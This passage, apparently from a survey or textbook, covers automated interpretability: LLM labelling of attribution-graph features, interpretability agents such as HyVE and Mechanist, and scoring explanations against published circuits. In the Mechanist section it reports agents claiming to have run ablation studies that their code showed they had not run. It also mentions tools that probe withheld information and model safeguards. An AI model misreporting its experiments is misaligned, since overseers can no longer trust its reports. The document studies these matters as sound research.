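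The text examples that activate a feature can mislead people too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook such a feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because they had looked only at text examples. They discovered the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers. The same check isn't possible for a feature about refusing requests, because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

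### ADAG: grouping neurons by their causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, from tracing a graph to writing its labels. They mostly studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used its MLP neurons as nodes instead of training a transcoder, though the labelling method also works with learned features. The tracing uses RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' modified gradient method, and keeps neurons that contribute more than a small fraction of the total for the five most likely next tokens.

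Human analysts usually label a neuron from the text where it is most active and from the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this focuses too much on the neuron's position in the text. They took 128 neurons from each layer and measured which earlier tokens caused them to activate. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. First-layer neurons also often had distant effects. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

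Their alternative is the *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists of numbers. Write $m$ for the neuron's activation, $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $z_j$ for the logit of possible answer $j$. The profile contains

$$\text{input}_i=e_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j=m\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

The first list gives estimates of how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The second gives estimates of how much the neuron raised or lowered each answer's logit. In the Dallas prompt, for example, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the logit of "Austin".

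To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. This measure is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites. With negative values set to zero, call the two similarities $p$ and $q$. Their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

ADAG averages this number over all prompts in which both neurons appear. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high, as these invented values show.

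| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

This matters because neurons often respond to the same word but have opposite effects on the answer. If they were in one group, the effects of changing the whole group would partly cancel out.

ADAG then uses *spectral clustering* to form the supernodes. Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the sum of each row of $S$. The method computes

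$$L=I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and neurons with strong links to one another end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into $k$ groups, though a person still has to choose $k$.

With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the answers. Running k-means directly on the profiles gave 10.3% and produced groups that were much less equal in size. The first set of groups still wasn't clearly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect separation. The score for k-means was 0.02.

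### How good are ADAG's descriptions?

ADAG writes separate descriptions of a supernode's inputs and outputs, and scores both by simulation. For outputs, the simulator uses the description to predict how much the supernode promotes or suppresses each possible answer. To score well, an output description must therefore capture something about the neurons' effects, which Bills and colleagues' method did not require.

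Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's. They used eight supernodes that people had already built for the Dallas question, so the comparison tested only the descriptions, not the grouping. The table shows four of the eight and the overall means.

| Supernode | Inputs: human | Inputs: ADAG | Outputs: human | Outputs: ADAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
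| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

ADAG's descriptions and the human-written ones did about equally well on inputs, and ADAG's did much better on outputs. However, ADAG wrote 20 descriptions for each supernode and kept the one with the highest score, so the comparison favours it. For outputs, the same language model wrote the descriptions and acted as the simulator, and it may work better with its own wording than with a person's. The result seems enough to show that a language model can write these descriptions, but not that it understands the circuit better than an expert.

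Next, they ran the full system on the capitals questions and set each supernode's neurons to zero to see how the answer changed. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| ADAG's label | Most likely answers after ablation |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

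These results fit the labels well. Without the first group, the model names the state instead of its capital. Without the second, it begins to name the capitals of other states, assuming "Oklahoma" is the start of "Oklahoma City". The third group normally suppresses the right answer slightly. Still, "Austin" remained the most likely answer after the ablation of the "Dallas Texas" group, so that group can't be the only route from the city to the answer. Ablating most of the other groups made little difference. Many of them had labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo".

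The short labels also look more reliable than some of the descriptions they are based on. The input description for the Iowa group linked "Rapids" to New York City. Another group appears as "Huntington state names" in one list and as "West North" in another. A summarizing model writes the final label from the two descriptions, and it may produce a sensible label from poor descriptions.

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to look for neurons behind harmful medical advice, where nobody had worked out the circuit beforehand.

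### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel and colleagues wanted to know how well the simplest possible approach would work. They used Gemma-2 2B with a separate transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, did all the labelling.

It first describes each feature on the basis of five passages that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three steps:

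1. Look at the 50 most influential features, name some useful groups and put features into them.
2. Go through the other features 50 at a time, adding them to a group, creating a new one in rare cases or leaving them out.
3. Merge groups that mean the same thing in this prompt, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

At each step, it also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, which lets it choose a suitable level of detail. In the Dallas prompt, for example, it might keep "Texas" separate and group the neighbouring states. Annotating a graph costs around five cents for 40 to 80 features and around 60 cents for about 585.

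The researchers compared the system's groups with groups that people had made for 15 published graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for groups that the system made from the top 50 features. In another test, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group. Human groups scored 81.8% and the system's groups 81.7%. Random groups scored 22.1% on the first test and 54.7% on the second.

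The first test favors the system, because the system formed its groups by reading the same sort of descriptions that the test uses. A person might group a feature with others that look unrelated to it but have the same effect in the graph, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan prompt. Such a group would do badly on this test even if it were correct. The scores therefore show that the automatic groups make sense as topics, but not that each group plays one role in the computation.

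A test on 100 questions like the one about Dallas comes closer to that. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the rest. The system produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained suitable features that the system missed, and in the last one it contained none. Suppressing the groups the system found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

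The system did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers partly by computing the sum's last digit and its rough size along separate paths. To see this in a graph, a labeller would have to distinguish features that respond to particular last digits from features that respond to a range of sums. Descriptions based on five passages of general text probably aren't detailed enough for that.

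Low cost also makes it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting each graph was. They looked at ten of the highest-rated graphs and found two worth presenting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features about rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, and a longer continuation read "Fork of the Flathead River". In the other graph, for a sentence about an Academy Award, separate groups of features promoted different award categories at the same time.

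The researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning, but "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features might only reflect that association. Intervening on them could help to decide between the two explanations. It is also unclear how many interesting graphs the screen missed, because the researchers reviewed only the ten it selected.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, look at how features respond when the prompt changes. They also use Gemma-2 2B, but with a cross-layer transcoder. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, called probes. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "A state in the United States is Texas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

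The system then records where each feature is most active in every probe. It assigns each feature one of four roles, using the first rule that fits from a fixed list.

| Role | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Detects one word | Most active on the same word in at least 80% of the probes, with no other peak |
| Promotes a word ("say X") | Clearly most active on function words such as "is" or "the", and not in an early layer |
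| Represents a relationship | Active across much of the text, without a sharp peak |
| Represents a concept | Active on several related content words, or in one of the first layers |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can check which rule produced a label, which is harder when a language model chooses it. Moving any one threshold by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the role assignments, so the exact cut-offs matter little. The four roles are a simplification, though, as statistical clustering of the same measurements favoured about ten groups.

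The system called one feature in the Dallas graph "say capital" because its highest activation in the probes was on "the" just before "capital city". The graph alone might have suggested that the feature detects the word "is", where it is most active. The label may be too narrow. The feature was also active on "is" just before "Austin", so it may help with the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

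Birardi and Paulo cite evidence that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be similar for trained models and models with random weights, so they tested their groups of features by swapping them. For a question about another state, they suppressed the features labelled with that state and its cities, and amplified the "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" features from the Dallas graph. This made the model name Austin for 40 of 49 states. The swap worked for 38 states with a set of human labels for the Dallas features, for none when they shuffled those labels, and for six when they amplified the 100 most influential features regardless of label.

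The two kinds of swap had nearly tied, but those with automatic labels amplified an average of 96.5 features, compared with 4.0 for those with human labels. The person had evidently found a few features that produced most of the effect, while the automatic groups contained many that added little.

The success rates also depend on searching for a swap that works. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, adjusted the strength if a swap failed, and counted the best result. This succeeded for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 31.5% when they used all three kinds of feature at a single strength. Random features succeeded for only 0.7% of pairs, even with a similar search over strengths, so the labels do carry information. On other subjects, the success rate ranged from 18.9% for painters' first names to 77.8% for book authors.

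Some failures show that a label was too broad. When the researchers tried to turn Vermont into Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The group labelled "Kansas" seems to have represented cities in Kansas generally.

### What evidence each labeller has

The three systems use different evidence, so they should make different mistakes.

| System | Evidence about each feature or neuron | What it may miss |
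|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Which words caused its activation, and which answers it raised or lowered | Effects on answers outside the top few, and any change too large for a gradient to predict |
| Patel and colleagues | Text that activates it, and tokens it directly promotes | Its position, its layer and its connections in this graph |
| Probe prompting | Where it is active in new prompts on the same subject | Its effect on the output |

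Text examples are enough to show, for example, that the river features in the "North Fork" graph concern rivers, but we would need something like ADAG's output list to find out whether they helped to produce "Fork". Probes that mention northern roads but no rivers might show whether the features respond to the word "North" or to the meaning of the sentence.

Probe prompting labels a feature as promoting a word based on where the feature is active, without measuring whether the feature makes that word more likely. ADAG measures effects on the output, but only with gradients, which can be badly wrong when a component's effect has levelled off. Patel and colleagues' system has the least information about the particular computation, yet it found the intermediate step in nearly all the capitals questions. Its success may be due more to the task than to the system, because a feature for Texas is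 easy to recognize from text and people already knew to look for one.

None of the systems intervenes on the model before writing a label. The researchers used interventions to check finished groups but did not feed the results back to the labeller. For instance, if ablating "Dallas Texas" leaves "Austin" as the most likely answer, ADAG has no step for finding the missing route.

All three systems start from graphs built with fixed attention patterns, and better labels would not supply the information those graphs omit. Even perfect descriptions of every node in the multiple-choice example would not explain how the model found 1945.

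## Agents that design and run their own experiments

ADAG and the other labelling systems work from evidence that a fixed procedure has already gathered. An *interpretability agent* also chooses which evidence to gather. It is a language model with tools for running experiments on another model, and it works in a loop:

1. Look at how a component behaves on some prompts.
2. Propose one or more hypotheses about its role.
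3. Choose an experiment that could show a hypothesis to be false.
4. Run the experiment and read the result.
5. Revise the hypotheses and run another experiment, or stop and write the explanation.

For example, swapping the two names at the start of the Mary and John sentence can show whether a head attends to the name that occurs only once or to the first name. An agent can write the swapped sentence itself, but a system that receives a fixed set of results can distinguish the two explanations only if the set includes results for that sentence.

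The design goes back to MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA explains parts of image models, such as single neurons. It can look up the real images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit images, and measure how the neuron responds to them. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, MAIA can generate a dog on sand and an empty lawn to see which part matters. The original version ran on an early GPT-4 model with vision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that writes its experiments more freely and works with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA itself to label visual concepts, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds.

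Some agents study a model only from the outside. They write prompts, read the answers and try to predict how the model will behave on other prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, considers explanations of this kind valuable if they remain accurate on new prompts, but they don't describe the mechanism.

### An agent for circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues applied the loop to circuits, using Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent studies one component at a time from a circuit that researchers have already located. It receives 20 prompts for the task and starts with the component's attention patterns and logit-lens results on ten of them.

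The agent has four tools. The first lists the tokens in a prompt with their positions, which the agent needs to use the other tools. The second returns a head's attention pattern, the third applies the logit lens to the output of a single head or MLP layer, and the fourth does activation patching. The agent can use all four on prompts it has written itself.

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses and requests more experiments, giving a purpose for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results as text. The agent's instructions require it to use patching. The agent decides when to stop, then writes a description of one to three sentences with a summary of the evidence. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

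Finally, Claude reads all the descriptions and, for each token position, groups the components that seem to have the same role. It runs no experiments at this stage, so if a wrong description puts a component in the wrong group, nothing corrects the mistake.

The tools also limit what the agent can discover. It cannot do path patching or see how patching one head changes where another head attends. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used both kinds of experiment to explain the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. The agent can find that such a head attends to the second "John" and affects the answer, but it would have to guess that the head does this by changing where the name mover heads attend.

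### One head, from first look to final description

Haklay and colleagues published part of the agent's record for head 9.9, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. In the first results, the head gave more than 80% of its attention to the person who was not the giver, and its output strongly promoted that person's name. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head might find the recipient of a gift, find anyone who is not currently acting, or just attend to names at a certain place early in the text.

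The table shows some of the prompts the agent wrote next. The first two are from this record, and the others are from its work on the same task.

| Purpose | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Does the verb have to be about giving? | Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to |
| Does the order of the names matter? | Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to |
| What if both people act? | Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to |
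| Do the names have to be people's? | The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to |

These are sensible tests. For instance, if the head attends to "Michael" after "talked to", its role can't be limited to giving. The agent concluded that head 9.9 promotes the name of a person who is not acting when the text reaches "to" after an action verb. It reported that the head did not do this for companies, and that ablating it lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

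Much of this agrees with the explanation researchers worked out by hand, but the agent attributed the choice of the right person to head 9.9, although the S-inhibition heads are responsible for much of that choice. The agent also concluded that the head passes on structural information rather than the name itself, because patching did not transfer specific names. But when Wang, Variengien and colleagues simulated the head attending to a name, that name was nearly always among the top five tokens in the head's output.

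The conflict may arise because the patching tool reports changes in probability. If a name starts out very unlikely, a rise in its logit would hardly change its probability. A person might have noticed this and switched to logits, but the agent's patching tool does not offer them. The final text also speculates about why a model would learn such a rule, but none of the experiments tested this.

### The one-shot system

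Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a *one-shot system*, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The one-shot system receives results from all the tools for 10 of the 20 prompts and writes its description in a single pass. For patching, the researchers picked 10 counterfactual prompts at random from the task's dataset.

A random counterfactual about giving usually differs from the original sentence in several ways, so patching between the two cannot show whether an attention head passes on a name or its position. The agent can avoid this problem by writing a sentence that changes only the name or only its position. Even so, the two systems matched the published explanations about equally well. In contrast, *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that an agent that tests competing hypotheses with targeted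 prompts improved on one-shot labels for single features in Google's Gemma-2 models.

### HyVE: separate plans for observing and testing

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues published HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), a stricter version of the loop. HyVE writes its own Python code instead of choosing from a few fixed experiments, though it also has a library of ready-made functions. It analyzes each component in three stages.

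In the observation stage, HyVE writes a plan that states what to measure and what pattern to expect. It then writes and runs the code and summarizes the results. It is not yet allowed to intervene on the model.

**Hypothesis.** From this summary and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, it proposes one role for the component.

To validate a hypothesis, the agent writes a second plan, which must include an intervention and the result to expect if the hypothesis is right. After running the code, it decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis. It is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

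If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again with a note of what it has ruled out. After three rounds, it moves on and keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, even though no test has supported it. After going through all the components, it gives each one a label from a list of five general roles and describes what the whole circuit does. HyVE receives the list only at this stage, so the labels can't narrow its hypotheses.

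Khan and colleagues mainly tested HyVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One of these models computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x". HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 apart. It proposed that the layer marks each "x". To test this, it replaced the output at an "x" with the output at another letter, and then did the reverse. These replacements produced 97% and 99% of the expected change.

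A refuted hypothesis can help an agent find a better one. In a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, HyVE found a head that attends mainly to the third number. It first proposed that this head is the main one carrying that number to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head is a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further than when it ablated only those two. HyVE could run this test because it writes its own code, whereas the patching tool in Haklay and colleagues' system reports each head's effect separately.

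### Where HyVE goes wrong

Agents that are free to write their own code often write code that fails. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models and examined each stage. For 17 components, they rated how well the hypothesis followed from the observations and how well the validation plan tested the hypothesis, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column covers the code for all 84 circuits.

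| Language model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

With the first three models, only one hypothesis in 17 went beyond the observations. The validation plans were weaker, and the model with the best plans also had the most trouble running them. Typical errors were arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and off-by-one mistakes caused by the special token at the start of the text. These problems seem easier to fix than poor reasoning, and Khan and colleagues suggest simpler functions that leave less room for error.

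The plan ratings are less certain than the other columns. Two people rated the plans independently, and their agreement was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table uses the lower of their two ratings. However, language-model judges that scored all the plans ranked the four models in the same order.

Many of the weaker plans tested whether a component matters, not what it does. For example, HyVE hypothesized that the attention head in the fraction model reads the marks from earlier positions and computes the running fraction. It planned to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. A change would fit this hypothesis, but also many others. The head might attend evenly to all positions, as it really does, or mainly to those with an "x". HyVE made the second claim in one of its descriptions of the head, and a closer test could have ruled it out.

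Another mistake was to treat observational evidence as causal. In the Llama circuit, the last MLP layer's output points strongly toward the right sum under the logit lens, but ablating the layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro often took such signals as evidence that a component was needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recognized these late components as redundant.

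### Is the structure worth having?

Khan and colleagues tested what the stages contribute by removing the observation or validation stage and rerunning HyVE on all 84 circuits. The table shows how often HyVE correctly described what the circuit computes.

| Language model | Full HyVE | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
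| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

The full version did best with every model, and it described or labelled individual components better in 14 of 16 comparisons. The benefit is clear for Claude and Gemini, but for GPT-5.4 the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs on a smaller set of 31 circuits.

HyVE keeps most of its score without any causal test, partly because it can work out a task from examples of inputs and outputs. Its instructions for writing the summary even give the examples priority if they conflict with the roles it found. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that HyVE identified the mechanism. Khan and colleagues say one should not accept a mechanistic explanation without causal validation, even if the first guess turns out to be right.

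A general coding agent can also run interpretability experiments without a prescribed procedure. In Goodfire's *you and your research agent*, for example, an agent ran an experiment to locate the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. Khan and colleagues tried this approach on 31 circuits with Anthropic's Claude Code, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information as HyVE. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE, in 76.7% of cases, but was worse at identifying the components' roles.

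Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Someone who read only the final explanations might not notice the difference. For this reason, the required validation stage is probably HyVE's most useful feature, even where it adds little to the scores. The full procedure costs only $1.76 per circuit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

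### Newer models on a related task

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a simpler skill, finding a feature that represents a given concept. Ten agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, searched a dictionary of 131,072 features from Google's Gemma-2 9B. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, wrote its own test passages, saw which features responded to them and submitted one feature.

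The best agent's features were almost as good as the experts' at separating passages with the concept from similar ones without it, such as English text about Portuguese. The agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100, and the experts' scored 98.9. The researchers also added each feature's direction to the model's activations and measured how much the output moved toward the concept. On this test, the agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8.

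The second gap is hard to interpret because the agents could only measure activations during the search, so they could not test a feature's effect before submitting it. The experts also had an advantage on this measure, since some of their features came from public presets for steering the model. The agents could design passages that ruled out wrong candidates, but they often misread the measurements they did have, which is a clearer sign of weakness than the gap.

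### Circuit Oracle: asking questions of an attribution graph

Haklay and colleagues' agent and HyVE explain every component they are given. But a researcher may have a narrower question, such as whether a prediction depends on something irrelevant in the prompt. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that answer such questions by following the edges of an attribution graph.

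In the Dallas graph, for example, such a walk might start at the output "Austin", go back to the features that promote it, then to the "Texas" features, and finally to "Dallas". The agents would have to interpret only the nodes they pass, which could save a lot of work in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

A *skill*, which consists of a written prompt and a few tools, adapts Circuit Oracle to a new kind of question without further training. The tools can include one for amplifying or suppressing features, so Circuit Oracle, unlike ADAG, can test its interpretation of the graph before it answers.

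Tan, Kabir and colleagues tested the system on three safety-related tasks: detecting reliance on irrelevant features, finding information that a model had learned to withhold, and testing how well a model's safeguards hold up under interventions. On each task, it matched or beat methods that were designed for that task and don't use the graph. These results show that the system can be useful, but an agent can reach a right answer without finding the right route through the model. The walks are also limited by the graph's gaps, such as error nodes and fixed attention patterns.

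### Mechanist: choosing the question as well

All these systems start from a question that a person has chosen. In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Mechanist*, described a system that can start from a broad topic, such as how to make language models safer. Four agents take turns:

1. The hypothesis agent chooses a question and proposes an answer. It draws on a graph of findings from 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from other fields.
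2. The experiment agent plans and runs the tests, with a library of 32 methods for analysing models and intervening on them.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments, and whether the conclusions hold with other methods, data or models.
4. The iteration agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. It also receives a review from GPT-5.4, a different model from the one that runs the agents.

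The third step addresses the problem of agents misreporting their experiments. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. According to the talk, agents can now run the experiments, and the bottleneck has become reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

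Wang, Fang and colleagues tested how reliably Mechanist runs experiments by having it check claims from 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Human experts scored its use of data at 87.2%, its experimental design at 83.3%, its execution at 92.2% and its analysis at 86.5%. It scored about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. Mechanist also ranked first when language models did the scoring, but by a smaller margin. Design was its lowest score, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that good tests are harder to produce than plausible hypotheses.

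Mechanist's own discoveries, made with Claude Opus 4.7, vary in how much they reveal about mechanisms. In one case, an image model with a preference for bananas generated pictures of fruit, and a filter removed all the bananas. A second model trained on the remaining pictures then drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% before training. This finding describes behaviour but doesn't identify a circuit. In a DNA model, Mechanist found a feature associated with helical structure in proteins. Amplifying the feature raised the predicted helical content from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature had no such effect.

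Mechanist's closest work to circuit analysis was a study of how models handle false beliefs. For example, the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey, but a prompt might say that James believes it was in Los Angeles, and then ask either where the final was or what James believes. Models sometimes answer one question as if it were the other. Mechanist ranked the attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their importance for each question, and then set the most important ones to zero.

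Zeroing head 4.1 reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts was still 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on the person's belief rose to 1.00. Zeroing random heads changed little. Mechanist also tracked the heads during training and found that the model learned to report the person's belief before it learned to keep to the facts.

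Wang, Fang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief. The ablations are good evidence that the two questions depend on different heads, but a simpler account would also fit the results. The person's belief is always written in the prompt, whereas the fact has to come from what the model learned in training. Head 4.1 might just copy a place name from the text, and the other three might help the model recall the fact. One way to tell these accounts apart would be to put the wrong city in the prompt without making it anyone's belief, for example as James's birthplace, and see whether the same heads still matter.

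## Scoring an explanation against a published or known answer

A language model can write a fluent but wrong account of an attention head. If someone already knows the right answer, we can compare the account with it. In *replication-based evaluation*, the known answer is an explanation that human researchers have published. Haklay and colleagues scored their agent this way on six circuits that people had explained by hand, and then examined how meaningful the scores were.

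### Three measures of agreement

The answer key for each circuit lists the published groups of components, such as the name movers, with a short description of each group. GPT-5, acting as the judge, matches each of the agent's explanations to the published description that fits best, and it can match several explanations to the same description. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores.

*Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose individual explanations the judge matches to the right group.

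*Cluster functionality accuracy* applies to the groups that the agent formed. The judge matches the description of each group to a published one, and every component in the group receives that label. Let $s_j$ be the share of components in group $j$ for which the label is right. With $m$ groups, the score is the average share:

$$\frac{s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_m}{m}$$

*Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. It pairs each of the agent's groups $K_j$ with a different published group $H_{\pi(j)}$, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that puts the most components in the right place. For $n$ components, this gives

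$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}|K_j\cap H_{\pi(j)}|$$

In an invented example, the agent groups the nine heads that act at the final "to" in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. It splits the S-inhibition heads into two groups and puts the name movers and negative name movers together in one. The table counts the heads that each of the agent's groups shares with each published group.

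| Agent's group | S-inhibition | Name movers | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7.3, 7.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 8.6, 8.10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The best pairing matches A with the S-inhibition heads and C with the name movers. That leaves B with the negative name movers, which share no heads with it. Five of the nine heads are in the correct group, so the assignment accuracy is 56%.

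For cluster functionality, the judge can match both A and B to the S-inhibition heads. If it also matches C to the name movers, the score is $(1+1+\tfrac{3}{5})/3$, or 87%. If it gets every individual explanation right except those for the two negative name movers, component functionality accuracy is 78%.

Assignment accuracy deducts two heads for each of the agent's two mistakes, although one mistake is more serious than the other. Group C mixes heads that raise a name's logit with heads that lower it. The split between A and B, however, could even improve on the published groups, for instance if one pair of heads mainly passed on the repeated name and the other pair mainly passed on its position.

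Haklay and colleagues analyzed each circuit's components three times and grouped each set of results five times. The agent scored fairly well but usually didn't match the published explanations perfectly. Its scores were about the same as the one-shot system's, and both systems' scores varied considerably from run to run.

High scores are also easier to get on some tasks than on others. The key for the greater-than task has only two groups, one with all the attention heads and one with all the MLP layers, so a system could get a perfect assignment score without running an experiment. In the key for Pythia-160M, three of the seven groups are single heads that lower the logits of words they attend to. A correct but brief explanation of one of these heads could fit any of the three descriptions.

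### Mistakes in the answer key

Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Haklay and colleagues questioned the explanations of a previous-token head in Pythia-160M and of the largest group of heads in Llama-7B's entity-tracking circuit. Prakash and colleagues had labelled the 40 heads in this group as value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it into the prediction. Both automated systems described several of these heads differently.

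To find out who was right, Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 heads on 500 prompts. Only 12 gave their highest attention to the right object more than half the time. Across the 40 heads, the rate ranged from 2% of prompts for head 14.13 to 90% for head 15.5. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the cases.

The original label has some support, since each prompt lists seven objects and a head that finds the right one 30% of the time is still doing better than chance. The 40 heads may well retrieve the object together. But the label fits the group better than it fits many of the individual heads. An agent that correctly reported that head 24.5 tends to promote the wrong objects would probably lose a point for it.

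Someone could correct the answer key and score the systems again, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the key or the system is wrong. A person has to investigate each disagreement, which is the work replication-based evaluation was supposed to save.

### Good and bad routes to the same answer

All three measures score only the final explanation. The agent tested its ideas on prompts it had written itself, which the one-shot system could not do. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage of the agent, but the evaluation does not score it.

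Equal scores are some evidence that the method didn't produce better answers, but the measures may be too coarse to show an improvement. Both systems start with attention patterns and logit-lens results from the task's prompts, which may be enough to choose among the handful of roles in the answer key. If the agent also discovers that a name mover works after "talked to" as well as after "gave a drink to", its score doesn't rise, because the published description doesn't cover other verbs.

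### Models that have read the paper

The paper by Wang, Variengien and colleagues on the Mary and John circuit is famous, so a language model may have seen it in training. Haklay and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no access to experiments or the web, and asked it to list the heads and their roles.

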